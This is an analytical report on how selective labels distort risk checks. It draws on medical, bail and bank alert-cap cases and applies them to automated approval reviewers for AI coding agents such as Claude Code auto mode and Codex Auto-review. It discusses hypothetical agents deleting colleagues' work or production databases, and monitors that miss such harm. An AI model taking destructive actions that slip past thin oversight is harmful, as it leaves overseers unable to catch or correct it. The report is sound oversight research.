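A cruder mistake is to treat missing outcomes as good ones. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study clinical data in which untested patients count as healthy, and warn that a model trained on such data could amplify the bias in who gets tested. Recording "no override" for every unreviewed action is the same mistake, and a check later trained on that log will rate band C as perfectly safe.

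Overseers of agents have one advantage over researchers who study bail. They can usually go back and check whether an unreviewed action deleted a colleague's work, whereas nobody can learn whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The PSA case is a closer comparison, because the cancer is either there or not and a biopsy would settle it, with some burden to the patient.

### How selection can reverse a ranking

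Selective labels can make a risk score less precise, and they can also reverse its ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found such a reversal in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

Doctors can confirm the condition only with an invasive test that involves threading a catheter to the heart's arteries. In the emergency department data that Schubert and colleagues used, 2,157 patients had this test, and 42,671 had neither this test nor a stress test. The researchers trained three models on the tested patients to predict who would later have a stent or bypass operation. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so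 a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients. For untested patients, the researchers checked the predictions against major cardiovascular events in the following 30 days. Those scores were between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients the models rated as safer tended to have more of these events.

This happens because doctors see more than the ECG. Some forms of the condition don't show up on it, and a patient with a normal ECG will usually get the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Many tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have the condition, and the model learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger. Among untested patients, who had no other alarming signs, a normal ECG actually indicates lower risk. In simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective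 and the model's input couldn't reveal one form of the disease.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested patients, and the events counted in that outcome can happen for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. A model trained on another hospital's cases of unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored only 0.402 for these events among tested patients and 0.310 among the untested. But a model trained to recognise heart attacks from a blocked artery, which tend to show on the ECG, scored 0.709 among the same untested patients, so the choice of what to predict made a large difference.

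The same thing could happen to an agent's risk check. Suppose a fixed rule sends all 1,000 deletion commands to a reviewer, and 50 of them (5%) are harmful. The agent also runs 9,000 scripts, of which 90 (1%) are harmful. The check can't analyze a script's contents, but users who notice the agent doing something odd send 200 scripts for review, 60 of them harmful. Even with perfect reviewers, the harm rate in the log will be 30% for scripts and 5% for deletions. A model trained on the log would rate scripts as six times as risky as deletions, when deletions are five times as risky as scripts.

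The usual statistical repair is to reweight. If people reviewed one script in 45, each reviewed script counts 45 times, so that it stands in for those nobody looked at:

weight = 1 / P(R = 1 | what the check can see)

Here the weights turn the 60 harmful scripts in the log into an estimated 2,700, against a true figure of 90, because they assume that users picked scripts at random. Schubert and colleagues tried a similar repair in their simulation. Weights calculated from the model's own input left the score unchanged at 0.378. Weights from the true testing probabilities, which reflected clinical signs missing from the model's input, raised it to 0.638. Researchers know those probabilities in a simulation, but an organisation would need to know what made each user suspicious to work them out.

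### Learning from decision-makers who disagree

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around the unobservables, which they called contraction. It exploits the fact that some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of those miss their court date. A strict judge releases 60, and six of those miss it. To find out whether a risk model would do better than the strict judge, a researcher would:

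1. Take the lenient judge's cases, because they include the most known outcomes.
2. Use the model to rank the 90 released defendants from most to least risky.
3. Remove the riskiest 30, which leaves 60, the number the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of those 60 missed court. The outcomes are all on record, since the lenient judge released every one of them.
5. Divide by the full 100 and compare. If four missed court, the model's failure rate is 4%, against the strict judge's 6%.

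With this method, the researcher never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, but it requires conditions that don't often all hold at once. Cases must be randomly assigned, because otherwise the lenient judge might have had easier ones. There must be a lenient judge with a large enough caseload, and the comparison can't go beyond that judge's leniency, so it couldn't test the model at a release rate of 95%. The method also assumes that the model would have jailed the same ten people the lenient judge did.

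Later work treats the assignment of judges as what economists call an instrument, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) describe contraction as a heuristic and list the requirements of the more formal approach. The decision-makers must differ in how they decide, and their assignment must be unrelated to the hidden features of the case. The assignment may affect the recorded label only through the decision and the true outcome. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label.

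With two judges, the formula for the share of all defendants who would miss court comes down to a ratio:

(18% − 6%) / (90% − 60%) = 40%

The lenient judge released 30 more people per hundred, and 12 more missed court, so 40% of the extra people did. To extend that figure to all defendants, Chen and colleagues must assume, roughly, that the people whose release depends most on which judge they draw are no riskier or safer than others. They consider this assumption too strong, so they also derive bounds for cases where it fails. In this example the bounds are 18% and 28%, because 18 of the lenient judge's defendants per hundred missed court and the ten who were jailed could have added at most ten more. The 40% estimate is too high because judges disagree mainly about risky defendants.

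To use either method on an agent, an organisation would need an equivalent of the judges. It could run two checks with different thresholds and randomly assign each action to one of them. The more cautious check would supply more of the outcomes because it sends more actions to people, whereas in bail the more lenient judges supply more. This would work well for comparing thresholds within the range that the cautious check covers. Existing differences between teams or users are much less useful, because people who choose looser settings may be doing different work.

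Overrides are also unreliable because reviewers miss some harmful actions. Courts record a missed court date whoever the judge was, but whether an action is overridden depends on who reviews it. If one team reviews more actions than another and also misses a larger share of the harmful actions it reviews, team assignment affects the recorded label through the miss rate as well as the review rate, so it is no longer a valid instrument. Contraction has the same weakness when overrides stand in for harm, because it would count the 12 harmful actions that reviewers missed in band B as safe.

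### The band that nobody reviews

None of these methods works for band C. Reweighting divides by the chance of review, which is zero below a fixed threshold. When one action in 45 is reviewed, it can represent all 45, but no number of reviewed actions from bands A and B can represent band C, where no action was ever reviewed. A longer record doesn't help, because ten years of reviews above the threshold contain no more information about band C than one week does.

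*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this is normal with selective labels, because the people making the decisions are trying to predict the same outcome that is missing. The cases they find easiest never get a label. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no data on how they behave when released. A model will still score them, but only by extrapolating from other people.

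So any figure for band C has to come from an assumption. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several ways of filling in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. One can leave those cases out, which implies that they are missing for neutral reasons. One can copy the outcome of similar people who were released, or trust that the judge was right to detain. Similar choices for band C, using the override rates from before the organisation dropped band B, give very different answers:

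| Assumption about band C | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|
| It is safe, because the check gave it low scores | 0 |
| It resembles its nearest neighbour, band B | 45 |
| It resembles reviewed actions in general | 144 |
| None | anywhere from 0 to 9,000 |

The true number is 45. The second assumption gives that number only because two errors cancel. Band B has four times the harm rate of band C, but reviewers in band B miss three-quarters of the harm. Nothing in the log supports choosing 45 over 144.

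De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a more careful way to trust the decision-maker. When experts almost always make the same decision about a type of case, their agreement probably reflects knowledge, so their judgement can serve as the missing label. The researchers tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. On the real data it made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few reports were of a kind that workers almost always screened out. In a partly artificial version with many such reports, a model trained only on investigated cases generalised badly to the others, and adding the workers' judgement corrected this.

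The suggestion makes sense for experienced call workers who hear every report, but it transfers poorly to agents. Band C has no expert judgements to borrow, only a setting that turns off approval requests. In band B, approval is nearly unanimous, but the reviewers overlook most of the harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the case where experts agree because they share a misconception for later work.

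Repeated updates can entrench a wrong assumption. If an organisation retrains its risk check every month on the latest reviews, each version of the check determines which data are used to train the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this kind of retraining can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never changes. The proof uses a small example that can be described in terms of loans. There are two types of applicant, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable number. Raising it increases the predicted chance that the small group will repay and lowers the predicted chance for the large group. With all the outcomes available, the best setting is zero. But at any setting above zero, the lender accepts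 only the small group. Everyone in it repays, and retraining on those loans pushes the number to its maximum. The model then gives the large group the highest predicted risk of default it can, and the lender's records show no wrong predictions because they cover only the applicants it accepted.

The example is contrived, and it shows that this can happen but not how often. Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses real outcomes where they exist and elsewhere assumes the worst within a range the user believes possible. The upper bound on the resulting error grows with the share of cases lacking an outcome and with the width of the range. In their lending experiments, the method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. For an agent with 98% of its actions unreviewed, the bound would be of little use unless the organisation had an independent reason to believe that harm in band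 C was below, say, 1%, which a 6% override rate in band A does not provide.

### When harm comes to light anyway

Besides overrides, organisations also learn about an agent's mistakes from incidents, complaints and reversed transactions. These provide outcomes for actions that nobody reviewed, and they aren't limited by reviewers' attention. For example, if the agent pays the wrong supplier, the right one will complain, and if it deletes a colleague's branch, the colleague will find out the next time they need it.

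Medical researchers have long accepted follow-up as evidence when patients don't get the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had that test. The researchers followed the other 74 and counted them as free of clots if no sign of one appeared. The ECG study supports the reply even more strongly, since Schubert and colleagues discovered the reversed ranking by checking what later happened to untested patients. They did not treat those later events as a perfect record of missed disease, but the events were enough to expose a failure that data from the tested patients could not have revealed.

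In both studies, though, researchers followed up a defined group of patients. An organisation that waits for complaints is counting only the harm that somebody notices, traces to the agent and bothers to report:

reported harm = harmful actions × share that gets reported

Suppose a fifth of the harm in band C leads to a report. If the harm triples, reports rise from about nine a week to 27, and the organisation would hardly need the override log to notice. If only one harmful action in a hundred leads to a report, the weekly average rises from about 0.5 to 1.4, and the organisation could take months to be sure that anything had changed. If the share reported falls from a fifth to a fifteenth while the harm triples, the number of reports stays at nine a week.

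Late outcomes are therefore enough when a victim will notice the harm, it surfaces before the organisation next changes its threshold, and people can trace it to a particular action. Misdirected payments often meet those conditions. Late outcomes matter less for harm that can't be undone, because a report that arrives after a production database has been lost can help set the threshold but comes too late to save the database. Some harm may never produce a complaint, such as customer records copied somewhere they shouldn't be or a subtle error in a report that everyone continues to trust.

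The share of harmful actions that people report can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, for example if customers give up on a complaints line that never answers. To measure that share, an organisation needs to find harmful actions that went ahead, without relying on complaints, and count how many of them someone complained about. For band C, this means reviewing actions that nothing flagged.

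## What happened when hospitals and banks cut their alerts?

Two organisations outside AI kept unusually full records of what happened when they cut a review queue. New York University's hospital system trained a model on clinicians' past responses and used it to withhold nearly half of one kind of reminder. U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, limited its money-laundering alerts to the number its investigators could handle. The hospital could compare whole weeks, but it could not know what would have happened if it had sent any particular reminder it withheld. The bank examined cases that its limit had excluded and found that many of them needed to be reported, but it then ended these checks.

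### A model trained on ignored reminders

At NYU Langone Health, the number of alerts that interrupt clinicians rose from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to reduce them, starting with a reminder about the shingles vaccine. Clinicians responded to this reminder in some way at 16% of visits and ordered the vaccine because of it at 5%.

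The system, SmartCDS, predicts whether a clinician will respond to a reminder at a given appointment and withholds it if a response is unlikely. Its data covered 695,311 reminders shown to 780 clinicians between January 2017 and March 2019. Clinicians counted as responding if they interacted with the reminder or ordered the vaccine. The inputs included the clinician's role and specialty and some facts about the patient, but the clinician's record of responding to the reminder affected the prediction most. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%.

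SmartCDS repeats the same steps every day:

1. It adds the previous day's visits to its data and retrains the model.
2. It sets a cut-off score so that half of the reminders in a validation set fall below it.
3. It scores the next day's scheduled appointments.
4. It withholds the reminder for appointments that score below the cut-off, except for a patient's first primary care visit.

The researchers and clinical staff chose the 50% target together, based on a test on old records. Clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 reminders that the model ranked in the bottom half. The researchers estimated that withholding such reminders would reduce vaccine orders by about 1%.

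That test measured what clinicians did, which may differ from what patients needed. A clinician might ignore the reminder because the patient was vaccinated elsewhere, or because the appointment is running late and the patient remains unprotected. The data don't distinguish between these cases. A clinician who never responds will also get fewer reminders, although that clinician's unvaccinated patients need the vaccine as much as anyone else's.

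Once running, the system created a selective labels problem of its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to the withheld reminders. Daily retraining makes this more serious. If the system counts a withheld reminder as ignored, it records its own prediction as correct. If it leaves the visit out, it trains only on the reminders it showed. Either way, a clinician who had become more willing to respond would have few chances to show it, other than by ordering the vaccine unprompted.

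### Comparing weeks instead of reminders

In early 2019, the hospital ran a six-week pilot in which it turned suppression on one week and off the next. SmartCDS withheld 43.67% of the reminders it could have shown. The weekly averages were:

| | Suppression off | Suppression on |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 |
| Reminders with a response | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |

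This comparison doesn't need the missing responses because the hospital can count every vaccine order, whether or not a reminder came before it. The same clinicians worked in both kinds of week, and the calendar determined which weeks had suppression, so their past behaviour didn't affect the assignment. If withholding reminders prevents many orders, the total should be lower in the weeks with suppression, even though nobody can identify the missing orders. Alternating the weeks also spreads a gradual trend, such as falling demand for the vaccine, across both groups.

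The design is sound, but three weeks on each side is very little data. Orders fell by 1.5%, and the researchers' test found no significant difference. The same kind of test gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% fewer orders to 15% more, so the pilot could not rule out a substantial loss. If weekly orders varied as much as they did in the pilot, the hospital would need about 13 weeks on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall. Detecting the 1% fall that the researchers expected would take more than six years on each side.

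Short alternating periods could also hide a slow effect. A clinician who sees the reminder one week may still remember the vaccine the next, which would not happen if the reminders stopped for good. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians may adjust to seeing fewer reminders by responding and ordering less. The stable total also does not show that the same kinds of patient were still getting the vaccine. The researchers infer that they were because the mix of clinicians who responded did not change, and they planned to check this later.

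Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a similar model on 6,453 prescriptions at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, with the doctor's identity among the inputs. They suggest recording every alert, including those the software does not show, and emailing each doctor a weekly report. This would give the doctor a second chance to notice a mistake, though perhaps after the patient had taken the drug.

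There is still little evidence on how suppressing alerts affects patients. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reviewed research published up to March 2024. Single hospitals had shown that software can learn from each prescriber's responses which alerts to withhold, but nobody had tested this in a randomised trial across several sites with harm from drugs as the main outcome. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of prescribing alerts in general, found that 10 of 13 randomised trials and 48 of 56 before-and-after studies did not report patient outcomes.

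### A limit that matched the staff

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve criminal money, are meant to evade reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. A report is not proof of a crime. Banks use software to flag unusual activity, and investigators decide which alerts lead to a report.

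The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives the fullest account of what happened at U.S. Bank in its *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as true in 2018. One part of the bank's monitoring software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, and another applied 22 rules for detecting signs of money laundering. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

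The bank justified the cut by arguing, reasonably, that the rules were better at finding suspicious activity and investigators should concentrate on them. But it also capped the alerts from the six busiest rules. For much of this period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and from 2005 it acknowledged in its own records that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels".

### Looking just below the line

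From at least 2007, the bank checked its alert thresholds with what it called below-threshold testing. Staff picked a small sample of cases that had narrowly missed triggering an alert, and investigators examined them as if the software had flagged them. If many of these cases led to a report, the threshold was too high.

By October 2009, investigators had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 had led to a report. In December, the officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering work sent these results to the chief compliance officer in a memo, which gives the rate as 26%, although 17 of 47 is 36%.

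If investigators work through cases from most to least suspicious and the ranking is good, reports become rarer as they go. A bank that chose its cutoff based on risk would stop where the next case was hardly worth investigating, so cases just below the cutoff would rarely lead to a report. At U.S. Bank, more than a third of the cases tested below the cutoff did. Every three extra investigations there would have produced about one more report, but the bank did not have the staff to do them.

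With only 47 cases, the true rate just below the line could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%, but even 24% is high for cases that the bank did not normally investigate. The ranking may have been poor, with risky and harmless cases mixed on both sides of the line. That would not justify the limit, because a line through a poor ranking does not separate high risk from low. The test shows only that the line was in the wrong place for the risk, but the bank's own notes show that the bank had set it based on staffing.

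The officer warned in the memo that a regulator "could very easily argue" for investigating more cases, and described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". After getting no reply from the chief compliance officer, the officer sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

In the results for the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the tested transactions led to a report, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The U.S. Attorney's account quotes the employee who ran the tests, who gave a range of 30% to 80% for the four rules tested. These figures can both be true, since four rates within that range could average 50%.

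In April 2012, the bank stopped the testing. According to the minutes, this was because most of the customers concerned would cross the threshold later and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample in which fewer than half had done so, and it ignored the delay for those who did. The main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank did not have the staff to pursue. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the regulator might read them. The tests showed that the department needed more investigators, but the department itself was able to end them.

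### What later searches found

The bank's new head of anti-money-laundering work arrived in July 2012 and soon ordered an end to the fixed number of scored alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with a score threshold. Staff had chosen the threshold to reproduce the old limit rather than basing it on risk, and the software kept producing between 380 and 610 alerts a month. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

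The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), began questioning these practices in 2014, and the next year it ordered a look-back, in which the bank re-examined old transactions. Together with the earlier test and a consultant's sample, this gives three measurements of what the bank had missed:

| Cases examined | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the line, by October 2009 | 47 | 17 reports (36%) |
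| Accounts that rules had flagged in 2013 but the caps had excluded | 68 | 26 with no reasonable explanation found (38%) |
| New alerts from the look-back | 24,179 | 2,121 reports (9%) |

The consultant's result is useful because an outsider, using a slightly different standard, found almost the same rate as the bank's own staff had years earlier. The look-back's yield was much lower, at 9%, probably in part because it went further below the old limits. It also covered other failures, such as money transfers by people who were not customers, so the 9% does not measure the capped alerts alone. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, on more than $318 million of transactions, to suppressed alerts.

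A yield of 9% means about 11 investigations for each report, compared with about three just below the line. The bank was therefore right to draw a line somewhere. Below-threshold testing could show that the line should move, but not how far, because it covered only the cases closest to the line. To learn how far, the bank would have needed samples from everywhere below the line.

U.S. Bancorp, the parent company, agreed to pay $613 million in total, Private Banker International reported, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after two years if the company kept to the terms. The payment covered the alert caps, the unmonitored transfers, and the bank's failure to report a payday lender who had laundered more than $2 billion through it.

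U.S. Bank had a clear precedent in Wachovia, another large American bank. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) found that Wachovia had capped alerts to suit the number of compliance staff. The bank repeatedly adjusted its software to keep alerts about foreign banks at around 300 a month, while it handled more than six million wire transfers a month for those banks. After Wachovia lifted the caps in April 2009, the number of alerts fluctuated and sometimes passed 500. FinCEN found little evidence that anyone had ever checked whether the number of alerts suited the risk.

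A review of past activity by 13 Mexican currency exchange businesses led Wachovia to file more than 4,200 reports on over $8 billion of transactions. The review covered all of those customers' activity, so it does not show how many reports the caps alone had prevented. Pressure to clear the queue also affected the alerts that staff handled. Staff had closed about 5,000 alerts about cash transactions without referring them for further review, and a re-examination of 100 of these found signs of suspicious activity in 85. Wachovia paid $160 million to settle with the government, without admitting or denying FinCEN's findings.

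A bank can also create the same problem by generating alerts and then investigating too few of them. In June 2013, U.S. Bank's software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, possibly with some duplicates, and staff reviewed fewer than 100. In its *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America, the OCC found that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to an investigation, and did not put enough resources into investigations. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order requires it to document how it sets thresholds, test them regularly, have them independently validated and tell its board whenever a threshold has let suspicious activity escape review. The bank must also conduct a look-back review of past activity.

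### Muting an alert because it has already gone off

U.S. Bank's software also stopped flagging accounts that one of its rules had flagged in the past 90 days, since an investigator might just have looked at them. It did this however suspicious the new activity was, and even if the first alert had led to a report. A 2013 review of three of the rules concluded that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

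Many hospitals mute repeated alerts in a similar way. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied how this affects a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scores each patient every 15 minutes. It ran silently during the study, so its warnings could not change what doctors did, and the researchers could see which of 31,951 hospital stays involved sepsis, including those that would not have triggered an alert.

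Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours above those who would not. The result was 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting the alerts for eight hours after each one. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the alert when it matters. The early alarm might still have been useful if it had led a doctor to watch the patient more closely, but a silent trial cannot test this. The study covered one hospital group and a version of the software not adapted to its patients.

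The closest equivalent for coding agents is the rule that always allows a type of command once a user has approved it. The user may be right to approve the first command, but the next one of that type may do something different. Merging identical requests avoids this risk because the reviewer still decides on every action in the batch.

### What applies to AI agents

An organisation that runs agents can copy below-threshold testing almost directly by having people review some of the actions that narrowly missed escalation, but it will usually need to review more than 47. The bank could learn a lot from so few because about a third were worth reporting. In the previous section's example, only 2% of the actions in band B, just below the new threshold, were harmful. A sample of 47 would contain no harmful actions about 39% of the time. If reviewers also missed three-quarters of the harmful actions,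 as they did in that example, they would find none about 79% of the time.

Alternating weeks has a similar limitation. An organisation could switch between two thresholds each week and compare the number of reversed payments or damaged files, even without knowing which actions a reviewer would have stopped. This works best when the outcome is common, appears quickly and is equally likely to be discovered at either threshold. NYU had more than 300 vaccine orders a week to count. In the agent example, dropping band B raised the number of harmful actions let through from 65 to 69 a week. Even if all of them were discovered, the organisation would need about a year of data at each threshold to have a good chance of detecting the rise, because the weekly counts vary so much by chance.

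The stakes also differ. If SmartCDS wrongly withholds a reminder, the patient goes without protection for longer, but a clinician can still order the vaccine at a later visit. If an AI agent deletes a production database, the data may be unrecoverable. The pilot's result is therefore a poor argument for withholding requests to approve destructive commands, even if a much longer trial found no fall in vaccine orders.

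Banks face people who are trying to avoid detection. Criminals split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 level at which banks must report them, and someone who can guess a bank's other limits might stay just below those too. This may be one reason U.S. Bank found so much just under its thresholds. An agent that makes honest mistakes has no reason to stay just below a threshold, so finding no problems there would be less reassuring about actions with much lower scores than it would be for a bank.

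Organisations using AI agents can also make the mistake of choosing how much to review first, then setting the threshold to fit. U.S. Bank did this with its 500 alerts, and SmartCDS did it by resetting its cut-off every day to withhold half the reminders, however many patients needed one. An organisation can check its own records for this. If an agent's workload doubles or it takes on riskier tasks, but the number of escalations stays at what reviewers can handle, someone has probably set the threshold to match the reviewers' capacity.

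## How much human review of coding agents is left, and how is its replacement tested?

NYU and U.S. Bank shortened their review queues, but people still worked through them. The makers of coding agents have gone further and had a second model do most of the reviewing. At the start of 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve most commands before they ran. By late November, a classifier made nearly all of those decisions by default. OpenAI has offered Codex users a similar option since April.

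Both companies published test results to support the change. The results show fairly well how the automated reviewers handle known kinds of danger, but very little about how much harm the reviewers miss in ordinary use.

### Many users had already stopped approving

Claude Code users could already let the agent run without any manual approval. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing gradually, but acknowledges that some users may only have been changing a cautious default to suit their preferences. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who used it that often may also have been more willing to skip approvals from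 the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but watching is a weaker safeguard against sudden damage, because an interruption comes after the agent has started and a deletion may take only a second. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The five common reasons that Anthropic lists don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that.

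People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, a person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

By June, permission settings had removed many of the remaining prompts. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users had a broad rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had one allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

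Users accepted 93% of prompts in Anthropic's account from March and 97% in the one from August. If users exempt routine commands, they should instead reject more of the remaining prompts, because those should be more questionable. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it calculated both figures in the same way, so the rise may mean little.

Claude Code also includes a tool, "fewer-permission-prompts", that recommends commands to exempt from permission prompts. According to the user guide *Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?*, it scans the user's earlier sessions for clearly safe commands that kept causing prompts, then produces a list for the user to paste into the settings file. Most of the guide's examples, such as listing the files in a folder, only read information. Exempting these commands is a sound way to lower the review rate because the exemption is based on what they do. Past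 approvals alone would be a much worse reason to exempt a riskier command.

OpenAI also advises Codex users to keep their rules narrow by exempting a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than everything that begins with "python". Users can have Codex analyse its past review transcripts before they change anything.

### Two automated reviewers

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on most paid plans started in auto mode by default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week.

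Auto mode has since become the default on the remaining plans too. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onwards. This change was in place by 23 November, when Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, urged teams to check which version they were running. Users can still switch to manual approval, and administrators can set it for everyone.

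The new default increased checking for some users. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because commands covered by that rule would otherwise skip the classifier. Someone who had exempted every Python command in June and accepted the new default in August went from no check on those commands to an automated one. The human review rate can therefore fall while the agent's actions are checked more closely.

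Codex starts from a sandbox. The agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there, but it has no network access. To do anything beyond that, it must ask. In manual mode the request goes to the user, and with Auto-review it goes to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's documentation describes what happens next:

1. The reviewer receives a condensed transcript, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the output of its tools, along with the exact request.
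2. It approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
3. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user.
4. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex ends the turn.

Auto-review now makes decisions that users used to make. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry still goes through Auto-review, which can deny it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

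Auto mode uses a classifier to review more of the agent's work, including most shell commands, but the classifier receives less information, only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

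Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

In manual mode, the user would have received 720 requests, a review rate of 7.2%. With Auto-review, the user receives three, which lowers the review rate to 0.03%. OpenAI warns that the proportions depend on the task and the settings.

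The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox would have gone unreviewed in either mode, so Auto-review changes only who examines the other 720. Even if the automated reviewer counts as able to catch harm, oversight coverage is at most 7.2%. The sandbox limits the damage that the unreviewed actions can do, which is a good reason to review them less, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

The three requests that reach a person are also a biased sample, because Auto-review has already denied them. Its dangerous mistakes would be among the 713 requests it approved, which the user does not see. An organisation that judged Auto-review by users' reports on those three requests would have the selective labels problem again.

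### What people still check

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Vorwerck's interviews with Anthropic's customers suggest that people still make some decisions themselves. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when Claude comments on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three chose what to review based on who a mistake would harm. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they don't show how common such habits are.

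People can also review an agent's code later, before it is merged into the shared codebase. That review is shrinking too. At Anthropic, changes merged into the main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes for five minutes each would take over 300 people a full working day.

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) reports that the team now aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. Automated reviewers first look for bugs and security problems. A classifier then determines whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though some parts of the code always require a person. The team tracks human approvals, comments and waiting time, which it wants to keep low. To check that saving time doesn't let more faults through, it also tracks incidents and the share of changes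 it later has to reverse.

That is a much better target than a low review rate alone. Between June and September, the number of changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share reversed fell by more than 40%. The total number of faults may still have grown. If changes had doubled and the share reversed had fallen by 40%, total reversals would have risen by 20%. Reversals and incidents also include only the problems that someone notices, so a security hole could go unnoticed for months without affecting either figure.

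### Where the labels came from

To work out how often an automated reviewer is wrong, someone has to decide which actions were harmful. These are the main published measures, with the source of that decision for each:

| Test cases | Result | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
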